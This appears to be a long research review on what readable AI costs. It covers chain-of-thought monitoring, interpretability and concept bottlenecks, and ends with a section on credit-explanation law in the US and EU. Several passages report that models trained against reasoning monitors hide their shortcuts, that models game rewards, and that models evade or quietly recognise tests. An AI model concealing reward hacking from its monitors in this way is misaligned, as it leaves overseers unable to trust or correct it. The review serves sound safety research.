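Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, using 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and a model with 10 billion parameters needs 15,000 tokens to do equally well. The smaller model uses 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, so the tax is 50% more computation per answer. The user may also wait longer, because the smaller model has to write 15 times as many tokens one after another. OpenAI's comparison leaves out this delay.

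The same drawback can also appear as lost accuracy. With 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, the developer in the example could let the large model write 1,500 tokens instead of 1,000, which would probably make it more accurate than the small one. OpenAI compares these two uses of extra computing power and finds that the small model is slightly less capable but much easier to monitor.

This makes the second tax look manageable, at least for the models OpenAI tested. But the researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The capability tests also covered the same kinds of problem as the training, so a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar tasks. And the method works only when a smaller model can reach the required capability by writing more, so it can't help with problems that only the largest model at full effort can solve.

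The two taxes call for different decisions. A developer who accepts the first keeps the monitor out of training and tolerates any resulting loss in performance. The second comes from the choice of model size, so it applies even if nobody has trained on the reasoning text. Baker and colleagues' wording was broad enough to include more expensive inference, but their experiment measured only the effects of training pressure on the text.

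OpenAI also tested using follow-up questions to get more readable reasoning. After a model has answered, a monitor can send it a question, such as whether it made meaningful use of a hint, and check the new reasoning. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had written little the first time. The new reasoning helped more than the new answers did. A developer could reserve such questions for suspicious cases, which would take less compute than longer reasoning every time, but OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and describes the results as preliminary.

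### A training run that put pressure on the reasoning

Google has published figures from a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's reasoning text (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The run didn't contribute to any model that Google released.

During training, words and phrases about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of a solution that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

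These figures measure different things, and the 61% drop can easily mislead. If the number of shortcuts had risen by the same 26% as the suspicious features, every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 silent and 89 openly discussed) would have become 126 by the end (46 silent and 80 openly discussed). Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only about 10%. The reasoning would still have revealed almost two thirds of the shortcuts, but a developer who tracked the vocabulary of hacking would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

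A single small run is limited evidence, but in a similar Google run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the direct pressure, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the decline. It also fits OpenAI's finding that monitorability hardly changed during two of its own large training runs, and even improved in the early stages.

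Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, and Google's run also put direct pressure on the reasoning. In both cases, the reasoning looked more acceptable but revealed less about what the model did. A model can satisfy a rule about how its reasoning should look by changing its behaviour or by leaving things out, and training rewards both equally. Models can also evade monitors in other ways, so reasoning with nothing suspicious in it doesn't prove that the model behaved well.

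Basing the reward only on the final output may not keep the reasoning informative either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, describes models that lost reward for mentioning in their final output that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, even though the reward never depended on the reasoning and the omitted facts were relevant to the task. If this also happens in realistic training, developers who want informative reasoning may have to limit what they reward or penalize in the final output too.

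### Rewarding text for being informative

It may also be possible to train on the reasoning text without teaching a model to leave things out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, that is, for how much the text reduces uncertainty about that output.

Suppose a model cheats on half its tasks. If it always writes "I'll check the code carefully" first, its reasoning can't help a reader predict whether it will cheat, so the mutual information between the reasoning and that choice is zero. If it states its plan each time, the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. Bakker and Anwar's reward favours stating the plan, whereas a penalty on suspicious words would favour the uninformative sentence. Their reward also requires no monitor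 or labels for good and bad behaviour.

The method improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Training had compressed the first model's reasoning text, the second had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. The method also made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses from reasoning that nobody had deliberately degraded.

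Text in a private code could have as much mutual information with the output as text in English. Monitors' predictions improved, which suggests that the reasoning remained readable in these tests. With much longer training, a developer would still need to check that people could follow it.

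## Does the cost grow as AI systems become more capable than people?

So far, researchers have mostly measured the loss in capability on tasks that people can also do, such as identifying birds and solving school mathematics. People developed their concepts for tasks like these, so those concepts may be much less useful to a model on problems where it outperforms every person.

### The ceiling on a fixed vocabulary

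Suppose that someone who knew every concept on a list, and combined them in the best possible way, would be right 90% of the time. This ceiling depends on the task and the list, whatever model uses them. An unconstrained model with 85% accuracy is still below it, so the vocabulary forces no gap. If a later model reaches 97%, the vocabulary forces a gap of 7 points. In general, the forced gap is

max(0, unconstrained accuracy − ceiling).

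In this example the accuracy gap can never exceed 10 points, because accuracy stops at 100%, but the ratio of mistakes has no limit. When the unconstrained model is 97% accurate, the constrained model makes at least 10 mistakes for every 3 of its mistakes. When the unconstrained model is 99.9% accurate, the ratio is at least 100 to 1.

Greater capability also reduces part of the gap, because a stronger network misidentifies fewer concepts. Tapli and colleagues found that a better backbone reduced the gap on ImageNet from 1.2 points to 0.4. A measured gap could therefore shrink for years and then widen once unconstrained models pass the ceiling. Trends among weaker models, including the scaling laws for Steerling-8B, can't rule this out. On noisy problems the gap may never widen much. If no one can predict rearrest correctly more than 70% of the time from the available data, and a readable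 list of columns supports 69%, the gap forced by the constraint stays at one point however capable the models become.

The argument that the gap grows assumes that the list of concepts stays fixed. If people add a concept that raises the ceiling from 90% to 96%, the forced gap for a model with 97% accuracy falls from 7 points to 1. Adding a concept that nobody has thought of yet is harder than adding one that people already have, which De Santis and colleagues did for about 16 cents per concept.

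A chain of thought isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, so a model can define a new idea in familiar words. That preserves accuracy, but the definition may be too long for anyone to follow.

### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, known for his work on interpreting neural networks, has suggested that models become more readable as they approach human ability and less readable beyond it. Hubinger (2019) describes the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, stressing that the post is an interpretation of Olah's views. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled versions. Better models have clearer concepts, and Olah had found the image network InceptionV1 more interpretable than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until about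 human level, after which concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien".

Hubinger thinks the final decline in readability may only reflect the limits of an unaided human reader, and that someone helped by AI systems might be able to keep up. The conjecture is about reading unconstrained models, but it also implies that a model near human level would lose little capability if it were constrained to use human concepts, since it would form similar ones anyway. The loss would grow as models advanced beyond human level.

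Recent work supports Olah's view that capable networks can be readable, though it disputes his account of the muddled stage. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable, so a lack of capacity doesn't seem to have made the original hard to interpret.

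However, the small and large versions had different concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has neurons for many specific kinds of car. A fixed vocabulary that included only "car" would hold back the larger network, even though people could understand all of its neurons.

Language models also look more readable than they did a few years ago. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. These percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

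Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases.

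Good descriptions of neurons can still mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many standard methods give plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which the usual analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Researchers therefore need to show that their methods don't produce such explanations for networks that have learned nothing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, includes random directions as a baseline. This check is useful, but a random direction in a trained network may still reflect some of what the network learned.

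### Shared concepts or alien ones?

Some researchers expect human and machine concepts to stay similar. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some ways of dividing up the world fit its structure better than others, so very different learners should arrive at many of the same concepts. The related Platonic representation hypothesis holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, because they all model the same reality. If this convergence extends to people, a strong model would mostly use concepts that people have or could learn.

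Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expects much less overlap between AI and human concepts. According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, if a system's internal categories couldn't faithfully represent the meaning of human words, interpretability would offer at best weak correlations that don't generalise well. A concept bottleneck would have a similar problem, because a score labelled "curved beak" would only approximate what people mean by the phrase.

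Agreement between models is weak evidence for either side. Two networks trained on the same text may share human categories only because people wrote the text. Agreement could also help models interpret each other without helping people interpret them. In a November 2026 forum post, *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt asserts that the Platonic hypothesis is right and that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. But a weaker model that can interpret a stronger one may still be unable to explain it to a person.

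A fairer test needs a model that outperforms people and didn't learn from them. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, with no human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for concepts that chess players already use. For each concept, they looked for a direction in the network's internal state along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. In one late layer, these directions ordered new examples correctly 92% of the time for strategic themes and 76% of the time for quantities taken from the chess engine Stockfish. A random direction would be correct about half the time.

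This supports convergence, but as Méloux and colleagues warn, a probe can find a concept that the network never uses. Schut and colleagues therefore also pushed AlphaZero's internal state along the directions for strategic themes. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes, so at least some of the directions affect its moves.

The same study found hints of concepts that people lack. The researchers fed AlphaZero 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games, then counted how many independent directions its internal states covered. In the late layer, the states covered 8,269 directions for its own games and 7,857 for human games, about 5% fewer, although the raw positions were equally varied. This measure is crude because it doesn't show how far the two sets of directions overlap, and directions don't correspond neatly to concepts. But the result suggests that AlphaZero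 shares some, but not all, of its concepts with people.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to find some of the missing concepts and teach them to people. Their study, later published in *PNAS*, is the best available test of whether people's vocabulary can grow to keep up with a more capable machine.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version probably knew something there that it had learned late in training. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it preferred with worse lines it had rejected, and looked for a direction v that separated them:

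minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal state after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its state after t moves of a rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping this sum small pushes most of those numbers to zero, which makes the concept more concise. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

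This produced many candidates, so the researchers filtered them in two steps:

1. **Teachability:** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. **Novelty:** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

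Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both steps.

Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw.

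| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | +42 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | +25 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | +17 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | +6 |

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In an early puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to attack a knight, tempting Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move left a weakness near Black's king that made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all of the first four puzzles on this concept and found it in two of the four new ones.

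Every player improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and no comparison group solved both sets without the lessons, so the second set may have been easier, or the players may have picked up AlphaZero's general style. The researchers did include a control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept.

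Some lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle about gaining space while behind in material, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

#### Can a vocabulary grow at a bearable cost?

The chess study shows that people can probably learn at least some concepts from a system that outperforms them, so the limit on what people can understand isn't permanently fixed. The study is much weaker evidence about how much effort this learning takes. Teaching each concept took the time of some of the best players in the world, who still missed more than half of the final puzzles. An ordinary player might learn nothing from the same lessons, in which case only a handful of people would understand the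 concept.

The filters also selected the easiest cases. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another version of AlphaZero couldn't learn quickly, so the remaining concepts provide little evidence about how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could ever understand. The researchers didn't build a player restricted to human concepts and add the new ones to see how much strength it gained.

The concepts also have no names. The grandmasters learned them from examples, as a birdwatcher might learn to recognise a species without being able to say how. To put such a concept in a bottleneck, people would have to agree on when it is present. If each generation of models uses more new concepts than people have time to learn, a developer would have to spend more and more on teaching, or accept unchecked concepts, to keep the accuracy gap small.

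### Stronger models write down less of their reasoning

Language models already show a related problem. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predicted text better, could do more reasoning without writing it in a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows. OpenAI calls hidden reasoning and this kind of control imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

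Capability can grow without lower perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) examines OpenAI's published perplexity scores, which differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason in writing. Perplexity has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3, so progress may have shifted from relying on written reasoning to making it less necessary. Some of the pattern could be an artefact, since OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and changed how its models split text into tokens.

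The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

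None of this shows that readable reasoning makes a model less accurate. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write out every step. But the written steps become less trustworthy as evidence of how it reached the answer, because the model no longer needs them to solve the problem. A developer who wants a model that needs the written steps may have to pay to run a smaller one for longer. Extra training of the kind Bakker and Anwar propose can make the steps more informative, but it doesn't make the model depend on them again.

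### Translating internal activity into words

If less of the reasoning appears in writing, developers can try to read it from the model's internal activity. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely, which proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and the company now uses such tools as the basis for monitoring models in use. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

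Anthropic published one such translator in May 2026, training it to write descriptions from which it could rebuild the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found that the descriptions became more informative over training in all three Claude models tested. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the tool revealed cases where the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. Signs of this appeared 26% of the time on one set of coding problems, according to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*.

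Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so nothing directly requires the descriptions to be true or even readable. They can contain false claims, and they vary with the layer the tool examines, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. A developer who trained a model to produce innocent-looking descriptions would also risk repeating what happened when Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor of its written reasoning.

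Translation doesn't change the model's accuracy, but the growing gap still affects the translation, because it is written in human language. If a model relies on a concept that people have no word for, the translator must describe it at length, approximate it or leave it out.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Chess would allow a direct test of whether the gap grows with capability. Researchers could train pairs of programs at strengths ranging from club player to far beyond any human. One program in each pair would be unconstrained, and the other would choose its moves using only a fixed list of human strategic concepts, each marked yes or no to limit how much other information leaks through. People would also have to be able to read the final step, which turns those concepts into a move. Otherwise the list could just name the piece on every square, which would describe the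 position completely but leave all the strategic reasoning to an unreadable final step. If the difference in playing strength stayed flat past human level, the simple argument that the gap keeps growing would fail for chess.

Researchers could add concepts like those the grandmasters learned and measure how much of the gap each one closes. A larger teaching study, with a comparison group and a record of the hours spent, would show how long each concept takes to teach. Researchers would need to repeat the study with several generations of programs, because the concepts could take longer to teach as they become less familiar.

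In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has done, how perplexity relates to the length of task its language models can complete without written reasoning. That would track how quickly models stop needing written steps. To measure the capability cost, developers would also have to report how much extra computing power a smaller, more monitorable model needs to match their strongest one, and on which tasks it can't match it at all.

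Anthropic's translator could provide another measurement. If stronger models rely more on concepts that language can't easily express, the translator should rebuild their activations less accurately from descriptions of a fixed length. A rise in error could also mean that the translator had too little training, so researchers would have to train each model's translator until its error levels off. They would also need to check that people can still understand the descriptions, since training could lower the error by turning them into a private code.

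## Has credit law made lenders give up accuracy for explanations?

Developers may not voluntarily accept the loss of capability that comes with making AI readable, even if researchers measure how that loss grows. Consumer lending offers a precedent. For decades, US lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused, while statistical models took over more of the decisions. But the law mostly regulates the reasons and leaves the choice of model to the lender, so it has probably reduced accuracy only a little.

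### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, Regulation B requires a specific statement of the principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

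The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains this rule in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice has to mention the car. However, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

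This is a demand for faithfulness, since the stated reasons have to be the real ones. It isn't a demand for a readable model.

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the official sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for the decision. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars only interpreted the regulation, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons.

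The agency also rewrote other parts of Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. The new rule removes the test for practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

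### From a score to a reason

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. To explain a refusal, the lender finds the factors with the largest shortfalls and turns them into standard phrases, called reason codes. Under the commentary, the lender can measure a shortfall by comparing the applicant's points with the average for people who just passed or with the average for all applicants.

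Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 140.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 45 | 80 | 35 | 85 | 40 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 50 | 30 | 65 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 40 | 5 | 60 | 25 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 32 | −8 | 35 | −5 |
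| Total | 140 | 202 | 62 | 245 | 105 |

The applicant's biggest problem is late payments if the comparison is with people who barely passed, but heavy use of credit if it is with all applicants. Both answers are accurate and lawful, so even a completely readable model doesn't determine the main reason.

A boosted-tree model such as XGBoost has no column of points to compare, because each of its many trees may use several factors at once. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a popular solution called SHAP, which divides each prediction among the factors using Shapley values. If an applicant's values are revealed one at a time, a factor's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when its value is revealed, averaged over every possible order. For factors not yet revealed, the calculation averages over other applicants' values.

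Suppose the model predicts a 30% risk of default for the same applicant, compared with 10% for the average applicant, and only late payments and credit use make a difference. Knowing only about the late payments would raise the prediction from 10% to 16%, and knowing only about the credit use would raise it to 14%. The Shapley values are then

late payments: ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 14) = 11 points

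credit use: ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 16) = 9 points.

The Shapley values add up to the full 20-point difference, and the lender would list late payments first. But separately, the two factors account for only 6 + 4 = 10 points. The other 10 come from the combination, which might indicate someone borrowing to cover missed bills. The Shapley values split those 10 points equally between the two factors, so the applicant wouldn't learn from the notice that the combination mattered.

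For a scorecard, Shapley values give exactly the same shortfalls as the comparison with all applicants, because each factor adds its own points regardless of the others. Shapley values therefore extend a method that the CFPB already accepts. The commentary also allows any other method with substantially similar results, but this standard is hard to apply to boosted trees because no factor has its own score to compare the results with.

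### A right to an explanation in Europe

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may let a computer alone make a decision that significantly affects someone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have made these rules much more demanding for credit scoring.

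The first concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It pointed out that the lender had made the decision. On that view, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because lenders generally don't know how a score was calculated. The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that if a lender relies heavily on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and the scoring company has to explain it.

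In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU then set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer learned only that the assessment had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

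The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a model's complexity doesn't excuse withholding one. But they ruled that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, wouldn't be enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. They suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

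A company could therefore publish its entire model and still break the law. Another company could keep using boosted trees and comply by telling an applicant that she would have passed if she had used 40% of her credit limit instead of 90%. This can be completely accurate about her but explain very little about how the model treats anyone else.

A newer law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit, adds to these duties for lenders that use automated processing to assess an applicant. The applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision. Member states had to apply the directive by 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Some were late, and Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported in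 October that Brussels had given Spain two months to adapt its law.

According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, the EU's AI Act also classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The duties for such systems include risk management and technical documentation. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Lenders will also have to assess a high-risk scoring system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.

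### How many points of accuracy?

Credit researchers usually compare models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen borrower who defaults than to a randomly chosen one who repays. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark in which Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on several credit datasets. Ensembles, which combine many models, had a consistent advantage of 3 to 5 AUC points. AUC measures how often a model ranks a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid, across all such pairs. If a scorecard had an AUC of 75%, a gain of 4 points would mean ranking 79 out of 100 pairs correctly instead of 75.

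Many lenders nevertheless still use logistic regression, which converts easily into a scorecard. In *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, a paper from the Spanish bank BBVA, Unceta (2018) calls the method widely established in credit risk and notes that FICO, the US scoring company, gives interpretability as one of its main reasons for using it. These lenders have probably given up some accuracy for readability. The law is unlikely to be the only reason, since simple models are also easier to maintain and check for faults.

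The benchmark also overstates how much accuracy a readable model must lose, because logistic regression is about the least flexible readable model. Some newer methods take useful combinations of factors from boosted trees and add them to a logistic regression as extra terms. A term for "late payments and heavy credit use" could then have its own coefficient, so a lender could name the combination that Shapley values hide. BBVA instead replaced its opaque models with readable copies trained to imitate them. Unceta reports that these copies kept good overall accuracy.

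#### The 2018 FICO competition

In 2018 FICO ran a public competition to test how accurate a readable model could be. It supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit (loans secured on the borrower's home), each with 23 factors. Models had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. FICO asked for explanations of the whole model and of individual predictions. It also wanted the estimated risk to move in only one direction as certain factors increased, so that a worse payment record, for example, could never improve an applicant's score.

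*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes an entry that a person can follow from start to finish. The model sorts the 23 factors into ten small scorecards of one to four factors each. Each scorecard produces a probability of default, and a final step weights and combines the ten probabilities. For example, one scorecard adds 1.799 points for an "external risk estimate" below 64 and 0.269 for one between 71 and 75, and subtracts 1.094 for one above 80.

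Over five random splits of the data, this model was as accurate as the less readable methods that Chen and colleagues compared it with. They had expected this because the factors already had clear meanings, the same reason that Rudin, one of the entrants, gives for tabular data in general. The entry later received the FICO Recognition Award, according to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021).

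The result is good evidence that a lender need not give up accuracy on data like these, but the data favoured readable models. With only 10,000 examples, a complex model has little chance to find subtle patterns that a lender with millions of records might exploit. Defaulters also made up about half of the dataset, whereas most real borrowers repay. And the external risk estimate appears to be the output of another scoring model. If so, the readable model relies partly on a calculation that its users can't see.

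Even this model's reasons were not always useful. For one applicant with a predicted default risk of 95.2%, it listed four factors. One was that the average age of the applicant's credit accounts was 48 months or less, and another was that this average was 69 months or less, which follows from the first.

#### What an AUC point is worth

A gain in AUC doesn't translate directly into money, because a better ranking changes who gets a loan only when it moves someone across the pass mark. Suppose a lender makes 8,000 loans, and a better model would replace 40 borrowers who default with 40 who repay. If each default loses $5,000 and each repaid loan earns $500, the better model is worth 40 × $5,500, or $220,000. But if the same gain in AUC came entirely from reordering people the lender would approve anyway, it would be worth nothing unless the lender also used the scores to set interest rates.

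A loss of 3 to 5 AUC points could therefore be expensive for a large lender or hardly matter. Benchmarks that report only AUC can't show how much profit lenders have given up for readability.

### Who checks the reasons?

An applicant who receives four reasons usually can't tell whether they are accurate, because the model is secret. Chen and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses one person for having too many open accounts but uses the same model to approve another with the same number. The stated reason may be true, but it leaves out whatever made the difference. Explanations that a lender produces after the decision can also seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues describe credit score reports that list a customer's low credit use as a strength and having too few accounts as a problem.

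Someone with access to the model therefore has to check the explanation. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the customer's value on every factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could test whether the explanation was true. The CJEU left such questions to national courts and regulators. A company that claims a trade secret has to show them the disputed information, and they decide how much the customer may see.

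This protects customers only if somebody pursues the case, and few people would spend years doing so over a contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019, but the Vienna city authorities refused to enforce the decision. The European ruling came more than five years later, and the case then returned to Vienna.

Several US federal agencies enforce ECOA, so the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on the CFPB alone. But *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer advocacy group NCLC, argues that the 2026 rule has gutted the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending. Although that criticism is mainly about discrimination, an agency that examines fewer lending models also has fewer chances to notice a false reason, and lenders who expect no inspection have less incentive to choose a model whose explanations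 are easy to verify.

### Do equal duties keep the practice stable?

If only one lender had to use a less accurate model, its competitors could identify some of its safest customers and offer them better terms. The lender would be left with more of the borrowers whose risk it had underestimated. When every lender must explain its decisions, none can gain this advantage by refusing to.

Banks' other activities provide some evidence that the duty to explain matters. Chen and colleagues point out that lending requires transparency, whereas banks can use models for marketing and financial trading without explaining the results. Lending is also where banks and credit agencies have invested in explainable models. Equifax has developed its proprietary NeuroDecision system, and Wells Fargo has described additive models. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a refused borrower has more reason to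 complain than someone who receives the wrong advertisement.

Equal duties also have to cover every company involved in a decision. Before the SCHUFA ruling, lenders could buy a score from a company that claimed to have no duty to explain it. Similar gaps could open if EU countries apply the consumer credit directive at different times.

However, equal treatment may not be the main reason the practice has lasted. Lenders can meet the duty with boosted trees and Shapley values without giving up much accuracy. Chen and colleagues doubted that the GDPR would give companies much incentive to go beyond explaining individual decisions, even when an equally accurate readable model exists, because such a model would reveal how the company's product works. On that view, secrecy matters more to a scoring company than any accuracy it might lose by using a readable model.

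A concept bottleneck would require much more than credit law does, because it forces all the information behind a decision through named concepts. A lender can combine the named factors in any way, as long as it reports the most important ones accurately. The European directive does bar lenders from using social networks as a source and from using sensitive data such as health records, however well these might predict default. But it does this to protect privacy and prevent discrimination, and the forbidden data might be just as easy to explain as the permitted data.

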